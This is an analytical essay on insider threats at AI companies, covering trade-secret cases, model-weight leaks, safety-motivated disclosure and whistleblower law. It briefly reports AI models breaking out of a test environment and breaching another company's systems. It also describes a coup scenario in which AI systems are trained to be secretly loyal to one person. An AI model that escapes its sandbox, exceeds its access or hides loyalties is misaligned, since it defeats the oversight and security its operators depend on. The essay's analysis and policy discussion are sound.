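Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026 over secrets about its devices, accusing it of a "systematic effort" to obtain confidential information (Gurman, 2026, *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple*). OpenAI replied that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. More than 400 former Apple employees had joined OpenAI's hardware division, which offered higher salaries and better stock options.

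Chang Liu, a former iPhone engineer, allegedly kept an Apple laptop when he moved to OpenAI and discovered a bug that still let him into Apple's file servers. He told a friend at Apple that this was "so funny". Apple says that he then downloaded designs and manufacturing details with her help, and that she joined OpenAI a few months later.

Liu already had the job, so he did not need the files to get hired. If Apple is right, he may have wanted to do his new work faster, and the joke suggests he did not take the rules very seriously. The friend might have been helping him, improving her own chances of a job, or both.

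Apple also says that Tang Tan, its former head of product design and now OpenAI's hardware chief, asked candidates to bring unreleased parts to interviews. One applicant wrote that he had not known people could take such things from the office. If interviews did work this way, candidates could have gained an advantage by bringing their employer's secrets, much as Xiaorong You did by promising Coca-Cola's coatings to a Chinese talent program. The candidates' temptation would have been a better job, with no foreign government involved.

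Other recent cases involve hardware. According to The Next Web, Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an employee of the chip designer Nvidia in a smuggling investigation, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China. Even if these accusations are true, they don't help explain why people betray secrets, because smuggled chips are valuable for their scarcity and anyone who can buy them can ship them.

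### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. According to their allegations, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), staff found a recorder with encrypted contents on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room.

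Prosecutors say cameras had filmed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to use it. They say he had also asked about meeting rooms and executives' buildings, and that on 5 October he entered the room and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere and found a similar recorder and his wallet. OpenAI dismissed him. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The complaint against him is only an allegation, and Bot Mutiny reports that the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

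Officials believe the listening device was meant to capture conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Public accounts of the case do not give a motive or identify an intended recipient. The charge is neither trade-secret theft nor economic espionage, so prosecutors can prove it without showing who would have benefited.

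His nationality is not evidence that he was working for Saudi Arabia, even after the accusations against Ali Alzabarah, the Saudi engineer at Twitter. A rival, an investor or a journalist might also want to know what OpenAI's executives discuss, and an employee might want to know for himself. Even if a jury finds that he planted the recorder, his motive could remain unknown.

### Does very high pay protect an AI developer?

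High pay can remove financial need as a motive. There is no public sign that Ding or Li was in debt. Aldrich Ames got into debt partly because of a divorce settlement, but someone with $7 million is unlikely to sell files to pay for one. High pay does much less to curb ambition, and it works best on employees who plan to stay at the company.

Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year and expects to stay for five years. A rival offers him $3 million for some files, and he thinks there is a 40% chance that his employer would find out and dismiss him. Selling would cost him an expected $2 million in lost pay, so the offer is tempting. If his employer doubles his salary, the expected loss rises to $4 million and he does better to refuse. (This ignores prison and conscience, which make refusing more attractive at either salary.)

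Now suppose he is about to leave to found a company. He thinks it has a 5% chance of making his stake worth $100 million, and that the stolen files would raise the chance to 8%. Those three extra percentage points make the files worth $3 million to him. He is giving up his salary anyway, so doubling it would not increase what he stands to lose by stealing them, unless the raise persuaded him to stay.

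In the cases of Ding, Li and Liu, the insider was preparing to leave or had already left. Xiaorong You uploaded files on her last night at Coca-Cola, and Chenguang Gong copied most of his after accepting a competitor's offer. An employer that relies on pay is therefore least protected when people are leaving. Warnings, log checks and prompt removal of access probably matter more at that point than another bonus.

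Founding a company also offers rewards that a salary can't easily match. MiraclePlus's standard terms are $300,000 for 7% of a start-up, which values the company at about $4.3 million. If Ding owned the rest of Zhisuan, his stake was worth about $4 million on paper a month after he incorporated it, more than 22 times the annual salary Rongshu had offered him. Such stakes usually end up worthless, but an ambitious engineer may expect his to succeed.

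Paying staff in stock should in theory discourage theft, because a theft that hurts the company also hurts the thief. But the effect on any one person is small. An engineer with $7 million of stock would lose only $70,000 if a leak cut the company's value by 1%. Stock that he would forfeit by leaving early is a better deterrent because he could lose all of it, but this deterrent lasts only until he has earned the stock and can sell it.

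Money may be an even poorer substitute for reputation. Ding was one of many mid-level engineers at Google, but in Beijing he could present himself as one of the few people who knew how to build such a system. A raise would not have given him that standing, though a promotion or a project of his own might have given him some of it.

Perhaps the best argument that the market protects AI developers is that a researcher can sell her skills legally. If a rival will pay her millions to change jobs, she gains little by stealing files and could lose both jobs. Judge Lin's ruling strengthens this argument because it lets the rival ask about her past work. Apple's detailed accusations, as Gurman reports them, concern only a few of the 400 people who moved. That fits the idea that most people who change jobs take only what they know, although Apple may not have discovered everything.

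A top researcher with many job offers has less reason to steal than a competent colleague who wants a job beyond his skills and hopes to pass as a top researcher. Chinese companies had rejected Ding over his experience before he began exporting files. In closing, a prosecutor told the jury that Ding "wanted more from himself" than his knowledge and experience could get him. Closing arguments are meant to persuade, but this claim fits the two years Ding had spent looking for a job.

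High salaries for researchers also do not reduce the risk from other people with access to the same files. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he took. Few of them could have been paid as much as Li, and some presumably had debts.

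## The belief that AI models should be open to all

An insider who believes in open source wants everyone to have the secret, so he publishes it. One way to tell him from a spy or a thief is to consider how he would react if the company published the files first. He would be pleased, whereas a thief would lose what he meant to sell. Linwei Ding, for example, had something to sell in Beijing only because other people did not have Google's documents. Theodore Hall's motive differed from both, because he feared a monopoly on the bomb and was content for one rival to have it.

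The phrase "open source" comes from software, where it means code that anyone may read, change and pass on. For AI, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. Few developers release all three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the standard definition requires. Some people who believe models should be open to all would be satisfied with the weights, while others would also want the data and code.

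A developer that publishes its own weights betrays nobody. Secrets can also become public through carelessness. On 31 March 2026, a security researcher noticed that Anthropic had shipped the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, inside a public software package. The leak covered around 500,000 lines, according to Fortune (2026). It included no model weights, and Anthropic blamed "human error".

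### The argument for leaking a model

A believer who leaks weights relies on four claims: that knowledge should be shared, that closed models concentrate power, that releasing this model would do more good than harm, and that an employee is entitled to override the owner. Many people in the industry accept some version of the first three. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter whose signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, presents much of the public case for them.

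The letter's example of shared knowledge is open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Copying a file leaves the owner with the original, but the owner loses the chance to charge for it, and a developer that expected every model to leak would have less reason to pay for training the next one. Most believers would also make exceptions, such as for instructions on making a dangerous virus. The first claim is therefore only a presumption in favour of sharing, and the case for a particular leak depends on what the model can do.

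The argument about power is stronger. The signatories warn that a few closed models would leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Some people distrust the closed developers' safety arguments because they share this concern. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say safety rules could entrench the largest companies.

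However, weights are of little use without the hardware to run them. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 550 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A leak of a model that size would mostly help companies and governments with data centres, though smaller users could rent access from them. Those governments would include the authoritarian ones that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says worry him most, so a leak that weakened one company's hold on AI could also strengthen a police state.

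### Can a release do more good than harm if nobody can undo it?

The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. They also argue that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect. Closed models can fail too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

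Amodei agrees with part of this. In a statement published by Anthropic, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes banning open models as a category. But he doubts that broad access always helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed.

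Anthropic sells closed models, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the question, and many of the letter's signatories have one on the opposing side. Some evidence from computer security supports his concern. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. A closed model could presumably have done the same, but its developer could have watched for such requests and cut off the account.

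The fact that a release cannot be undone matters most when the leaker is unsure whether the model is safe. If he waits and it turns out to be safe, he can still publish it, and the public loses some months of access. But he cannot recall the copies of a dangerous model once he has published it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that people had copied Claude Code's source to several public repositories within hours of the leak's discovery.

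Leaked weights are also worse for the public than published ones. A hospital or an established company would probably avoid a stolen model because its owner could sue, but criminals would not care. So a leak would provide fewer of the benefits of openness than publication would, without preventing the misuse that critics worry about.

### May an employee override the owner?

The fourth claim has the least support. The companies that signed the letter want owners to be free to publish their models, and several of them keep their own best models closed. None of them argues that an engineer should publish a model against his employer's wishes.

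Writers have a fair complaint when developers build models from their books, articles and websites without asking permission, as often happens. A believer might say the company therefore has a weak claim to the model, but the complaint supports payment or legal rights for the writers. It doesn't make one engineer their representative, and many of them might object to having their work in a model that nobody can withdraw.

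The unilateralist's curse applies here too, since several hundred people may be able to copy the weights. An engineer who accepts the first three claims can also argue within the company for publishing the weights, resign and make the case publicly, or help another developer build an open model. He needs the fourth claim only if he has good reason to think none of these options would work in time.

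### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. The next month someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reports that copies soon spread through torrents, which let people share files directly between computers. In June two members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to Meta about the model's "unrestrained availability" and asked how the company had assessed the risk.

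The source may have been an approved researcher rather than a Meta employee, and so an insider only in the broad sense of someone trusted with access. His motive is unknown. The closest thing to a clue is a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the torrent link, which Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* interpreted as mocking the application process. But the person who wrote the request may not have been the leaker, and mockery would fit a prank or a wish to show off as well as it fits a belief in openness.

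In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared online, and users found that it performed better than most models they could download. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was his company's. According to VentureBeat, he said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. According to The Decoder, the file was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. It carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy.

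Mensch's word "over-enthusiastic" suggests that the employee was excited about the model rather than acting on principle, or at least that he was not hostile to Mistral. But Mensch had reason to make the leak sound friendly, since Mistral had built its reputation by publishing weights and needed its customers' trust. The employee has not given a public account. He may have thought that a company known for open models would hardly mind, in which case Mistral's own openness made him less reluctant to leak.

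Neither leaker has therefore been proven to have acted from a belief in open source, but both leaks show that a developer's secrets can escape through people it doesn't employ. The leaks don't settle the argument about harm either, because both models were weak by the standards of 2026. Meta released Llama 2 openly in July 2023, four months after the LLaMA leak. A believer in openness might take that as vindication, but Meta may have planned the release anyway.

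A more recent and much more doubtful claim dates from November 2026, when an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, claimed in *numbat* to have posted part of an unfinished Anthropic model. The user's evidence was that the files were consistent with one another and that the name "numbat" appeared in the leaked Claude Code source. A hoaxer could have read that name months earlier and generated files to match. The user gave no motive and refused to explain where the files came from, so the post is not evidence that any insider leaked anything.

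### Swartz, Manning and Snowden

Better-documented leakers outside AI held quite different beliefs about openness. Aaron Swartz, an American programmer, came closest to believing that knowledge itself should be free. In a 2008 manifesto on paywalled scientific papers, he urged readers to "make our copies and share them with the world". In 2010 and 2011 he downloaded millions of academic articles over the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. The manifesto is good evidence of his beliefs because he wrote it before anyone suspected him, but it is weaker evidence of what he planned to do with the articles. He never published them, and he may have wanted them for research, since he had earlier analysed a large collection of legal papers for that purpose.

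Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to the website WikiLeaks in 2010. In a private online chat before her arrest, she wrote that "information should be free", and that if she had been more malicious she could have sold it to Russia or China. She added that another state would only use the information to gain an edge, whereas releasing it openly would make it a public good. Someone who would publish model weights rather than sell them would reason in nearly the same way. At her trial, she put more emphasis on starting a public debate about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

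Edward Snowden believed in a narrower kind of openness. He wanted the public to know about government surveillance, and he let journalists decide what to print. He told The Guardian in 2013 that he had held back some documents because "harming people isn't my goal". An AI employee who reasoned as he did might release a memo about a dangerous model, but would have no reason to release its weights.

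Even Swartz's case is an imperfect comparison for leaking model weights. He downloaded papers that scientists could already read through their universities. Weights give people abilities as well as information, and someone can believe in open access to science without wanting everyone to have every ability.

### What a leak would add to lawful publication

AI researchers who hold this belief have a lawful alternative that the atomic scientists lacked. They can work for a developer that publishes its model weights, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI in China, or for the American research institute Ai2, which Lambert lists among the few that also release training data and code. These employers probably lower the risk of leaks at closed companies by drawing away the people who feel most strongly about openness.

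Open models are also close behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

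Someone who leaked the best public closed model might therefore bring open access to that level of ability forward by only about three months. Suppose each month is worth 1 unit of public benefit, for a total gain of 3, and there is a 5% chance that attackers use the model to do 100 units of damage that defenders could have prevented with three more months to prepare. The expected damage is 5, so the leak does more harm than good. At a 2% chance, the expected damage is 2 and the leak does slightly more good than harm, but the leaker would be risking a prison sentence for a small and uncertain gain.

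The gap may be larger than these indexes suggest. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. An American who wants to work on open models without joining a Chinese company also has fewer options. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure.

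Developers can also change their minds. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its earlier strategy. In August the company turned back towards open weights, publishing Muse Glimmer and promising the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). That spring, someone who had joined Meta because it published its models would have had a grievance as well as a conviction, and could have told himself that leaking the weights was only carrying out the policy he had signed up for. A legal ban on open weights would do more than one company's reversal to close off the lawful alternative to leaking. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

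Believers are probably most tempted to leak unreleased models. Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a company starts selling access to a model six months after finishing it, and open developers match it three months after that launch. A leak at launch would bring open access forward by three months, but a leak as soon as the model is finished would bring it forward by nine. Outsiders would then have had no chance to test what the model can do before it leaked.

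## Safety beliefs about who should hold advanced AI

An employee who worries about safety would usually hate to see an untested model published, but he may also think his own company is a dangerous place to keep it. He has a safety motive for betraying a secret if he would have kept it without the belief that the technology, or the people in charge of it, endangered others.

### Four beliefs and the acts that fit them

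Some worried insiders think the public must be warned, and some think development must slow down. Others distrust their own company or its leaders, and a few may think advanced AI would be safer with another holder, such as a government, a rival or a group of countries. We can tell these beliefs apart by asking what would satisfy the insider. For example, honest publication of the company's test results might satisfy someone who wants to warn the public, but it would do little for someone who wants a new chief executive.

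| Belief | Lawful acts | Acts that may break the law or a contract |
|---|---|---|
| The public must be warned | Resigning and speaking out, reporting a danger to a regulator | Giving journalists confidential documents |
| Development must slow down | Refusing certain work, petitioning a government | Sabotaging a training run |
| This company or its leaders should not control AI | Appealing to the board, supporting a court case | Leaking internal messages to bring down the chief executive |
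| Another holder would be safer | Joining a rival, campaigning for a public AI project | Passing model weights or training methods to that holder |

Among safety beliefs, only the belief that someone else would handle advanced AI more safely gives an insider a direct reason to pass on technical secrets. Model weights are of little use for warning the public, because a test report or an internal email is much easier to understand. Someone who wants AI to slow down has a good reason to keep the weights secret, since whoever received them could move faster. An insider who distrusts a company's leaders could hand its secrets to a competitor, but only if he thought the competitor would be better or would at least weaken those leaders. The number of employees who worry about safety is therefore a poor guide to how many might betray secrets.

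### Daniel Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter

OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. OpenAI wanted departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values Kokotajlo's shares at nearly $2 million. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

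His willingness to lose that much money is better evidence of his motive than anything he said. But it is evidence only of why he wanted to speak out, and he is not known to have revealed any trade secret. In 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how advanced AI might go wrong, which did not depend on OpenAI's secrets.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from disclosing the risks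 themselves, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal.

The letter set out four principles for companies. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff discuss risks publicly as long as trade secrets stayed protected, and would not punish staff who published confidential information about risk after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should raise concerns through it first.

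### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a team studying how to control future AI systems, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning. The Decoder noted at the time that OpenAI had not commented and that nobody outside the company knew what the two had allegedly leaked.

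Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast that June, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises. He said he had written an internal memo about weaknesses in OpenAI's security and received a formal warning after raising the matter with the board. By his account, OpenAI cited this as one of the reasons when it dismissed him, and questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company". OpenAI also accused him of sharing a document that contained sensitive information. He said the document was a safety paper he had sent to outside researchers for comment, which he considered normal practice, and he denied that it was sensitive.

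OpenAI later said that it had not dismissed him for raising security concerns, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. Neither side has published the document, so outsiders cannot tell whose description of it is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may be quicker to punish a minor breach by someone who has already annoyed its managers.

Aschenbrenner is an odd example of a disloyal insider, even if OpenAI's version is correct. He complained that the company did too little to protect its secrets from foreign spies. In essays he published two months after his dismissal, he argued that the American government would need to take a leading role in the most advanced AI work and keep it away from China. He therefore believed that the technology would be safer if someone else held it, and he promoted that belief in writing. According to Fortune (2025),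 he then based a hedge fund on the essays.

### Resignations, petitions and dismissals since 2025

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and was frightened by the pace of AI development. That April, 12 former OpenAI employees who distrusted the leaders' plans asked a federal court to hear their argument that the company's non-profit parent should keep control of it.

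The best-known resignation was Jacob Coxon's in September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's had but were "locked in a race to get there first". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

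Fear of extinction can lead some researchers to resign and others to stay. Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him but stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another team, wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

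Believing that some companies would be safer holders of advanced AI than others often makes an employee more loyal. Coxon described a theory, common at Anthropic, that no rival would be as responsible and that Anthropic should therefore develop advanced AI first. Someone who accepts this has a strong reason to protect the company's secrets. If he later decides that another company is safer, he can usually move there. Jan Leike, who jointly led Aschenbrenner's team, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, criticised its safety culture and that month joined Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI.

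Staff who want development to slow down have mostly signed petitions. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which called on the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The number later passed 1,300. The signatories did not ask any company to stop alone, because each was under "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Few employees are likely to feel that they must act in secret on a belief that their chief executive shares in public, though some may doubt that he means it.

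Dismissals are harder to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues think the case shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. They may be right, but the same uncertainty also makes it hard for a company to disprove it.

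That autumn, David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published an essay criticising the company's culture and calling for standards closer to those of the nuclear industry, according to NewsRadio 1040 WHO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). A week later, Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's latest firings showed the danger of self-regulation. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), so he has both knowledge of the question and a professional interest in it.

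### No known case of secrets passed on for safety reasons

No AI employee is publicly known to have passed model weights or technical secrets to a rival or a state for safety reasons. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room will stand trial on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*), but nothing made public suggests that safety was his motive. Linwei Ding and the others accused of stealing AI secrets seem to have wanted better careers or their own companies.

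There also seem to be no known cases of sabotage for safety reasons. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model, but press reports attributed the interference to a quarrel over computing resources.

The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that the motive is weak, because spies who act on belief and take no money can stay hidden for years, as Oscar Seborer did, and because the most powerful AI systems are new. But the safety beliefs have been common among AI staff for years, and hundreds of people have acted on them in public, so people with these fears evidently have ways to act on them other than spying.

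An attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 is poor evidence of what worried employees might do. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old from Texas of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the gate and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. He had no job at an AI company and no access to its secrets, and new details about his mental health emerged at a July hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he carried a document about "our impending extinction". Groups that campaign on the dangers of AI condemned the violence.

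### The anti-monopoly argument applied to AI

An AI employee could still reason as Theodore Hall did about the bomb, and his argument would need the same five premises.

*The danger of a monopoly.* *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed recent reasons to fear a monopoly on advanced AI. Dictators today need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but an army or civil service staffed by AI might obey one person. The head of an AI company could also have its systems trained to be secretly loyal to him and to pass that loyalty on to the systems they help design. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a seizure of power or design weapons.

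Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher if only one project is at the frontier. At the end of 2026 no company has such a monopoly, since several American developers compete closely and the best open-weight models are a few months behind. So an insider would have to fear a future monopoly, perhaps because he expects the first company to automate AI research to pull far ahead. He might also feel that time is short. Forethought points out that AI systems could develop weapons without human workers, so the people who could now reveal a plot may one day not be there.

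A second holder with equally good AI could detect or resist a rival's attempt to seize power, but it would also compete with that rival. Coxon, Marks and *Pacing the Frontier* all describe competition as a reason companies do not slow down. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off holding back together but each loses by holding back alone. Each new holder is also one more party that has to agree to a pause and keep to it.

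A leak makes the world safer only if it reduces the risk of someone seizing power by more than it raises the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone developer has a 10% chance of seizing power and a 5% chance of losing control of its AI. The chance that at least one of these happens is 14.5%. A leak that creates a second developer cuts the chance of a seizure of power to 4%, but the race makes both developers careless, so each now has an 8% chance of losing control. The total risk rises to about 19%. If the lone developer's chance of seizing power had been 20%, the total would have started at 24%, and the same leak would have lowered it. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to say which case we are in.

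The claim that a leak would bring this about sooner is stronger for AI than it was for the bomb in one way. A country with the bomb's design still had to produce uranium or plutonium, while anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights immediately. But a stolen model soon goes out of date. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a much more powerful successor to its Astra model on 28 August 2026, when Astra was its most capable public model. To keep a second holder level with the first, the insider would have to become a mole and steal repeatedly.

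Leaking model weights to a government would leave the danger that a few people will use them to seize power, and would create a second place where that could happen. Forethought's argument about this danger applies to heads of state and generals as much as to chief executives, and to democracies as well as dictatorships.

AI staff also disagree about who can safely hold advanced AI. Aschenbrenner wanted the American government to take a larger role, but TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the signers urged limits on military AI and accused officials of pressing companies to abandon ethical limits. Someone who agreed with Coxon that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is responsible would have no reason to give either company's secrets to the other.

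The unilateralist's curse applies to an AI employee who decides alone to pass on secrets, as it did to Hall at Los Alamos. The employee has less excuse than Hall, because he can read what more than 1,000 of his colleagues have signed. They asked for international coordination and said nothing in favour of passing secrets to anybody.

Forethought's remedies also differ from a leak. It recommends sharing AI capabilities with several independent parties, being open about what models can do, and having governments buy from more than one supplier. But it also recommends strong security, including against a company's own senior executives, to prevent anyone from getting a copy without safeguards, which is what a leak of the weights would create. An outside body can have access to a model, and even inspect it for secret loyalties, without being able to remove its safeguards. An insider who wants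 to prevent a monopoly could campaign for that kind of access instead of leaking the weights.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

AI insiders have compared themselves to the atomic scientists. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter, wrote that while at the company he had sometimes dreamed about being a nuclear physicist. He had joined a team that hoped to prepare for systems smarter than most humans, and he did not think anyone knew how to control such systems. Like the scientists at Los Alamos, AI researchers are a small group with early knowledge of a powerful technology, and some took up the work because they feared that worse people would build it first.

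The comparison with Hall is weaker as a justification for leaking AI secrets. Hall worried about what people would do with the bomb, and a Soviet bomb could deter an American leader from using his. Deterrence cannot work on an AI system that its developer has lost control of. If that is the main danger, a second holder adds another chance of disaster without deterring anyone. A foreign rival would also offer little protection against a coup at home, because its threats would be aimed at the country the coup's leaders controlled.

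The two groups of scientists also had very different alternatives to betraying secrets. Joseph Rotblat had to leave the bomb project in silence, but Coxon could explain his resignation to millions of people the same day, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. The public did not know about the bomb in 1944, whereas more than a billion people now use AI. However, only insiders know what unreleased models can do, as was the case with the bomb.

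### Lawful ways to raise the alarm

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for AI whistleblowers. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at the largest developers. They may report breaches of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who used it informed.

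These protections have limits. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may not be covered, even if he is the first to notice a danger. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. An older California law covers ordinary employees too, but LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that it protects only reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous training run may be legal. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials or a lawyer has the same limit.

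Money can also encourage lawful reporting. The Justice Department runs a pilot program that offers large awards for reporting corporate crime. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise, notes that the program pays only for information the department does not already have, which gives employees a reason to report there before telling their managers. Such a program might give an insider with debts a better option than selling files, but it offers nothing to someone who has seen a danger but no crime.

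Four companies told the Future of Life Institute that they protect staff who raise concerns in good faith without being certain of a violation (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Staff do not seem to trust their companies to handle such concerns. In an AIWI survey of employees at leading AI companies, none of the respondents was confident that their company would understand their concerns or act on them. Such a unanimous result suggests a small sample, and people who distrust their employer are probably more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's questions. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on another study, in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. Keeping quiet in a meeting is much less serious than distrusting every channel, but both findings suggest that staff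 have more concerns than their companies hear about.

AIWI told Transformer that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees whether they wanted internal channels (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). The few well-documented cases are more encouraging. AIWI examined six publicly named whistleblowers at AI and technology companies; its full database also contains 16 anonymous cases. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and the company changed something in every case. These cases may be unusually successful, since a complaint that achieves nothing is less likely to become public.

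Distrust of official channels weakens one of the inhibitions against betraying secrets, because an insider who thinks nobody will listen can tell himself that he has no other choice. The distrust does not by itself give anyone a motive to betray them.

### Are safety-minded staff a security risk?

Some security-minded critics would argue that safety beliefs can lead insiders to betray secrets. If an employee believes that his company may cause human extinction, no salary can outweigh his reason to break its rules, and prison seems minor compared with the disaster he hopes to prevent. Communist conviction had a similar effect on Klaus Fuchs. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI had a worry like this when it asked about his team's loyalty.

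The usual reply is that warning people is not betrayal. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes concerns about risk, which are arguments that a system could cause harm, from trade secrets, which could help another organisation copy the system. The Right to Warn letter made an exception for trade secrets because someone can explain why a model is dangerous without helping anybody build it.

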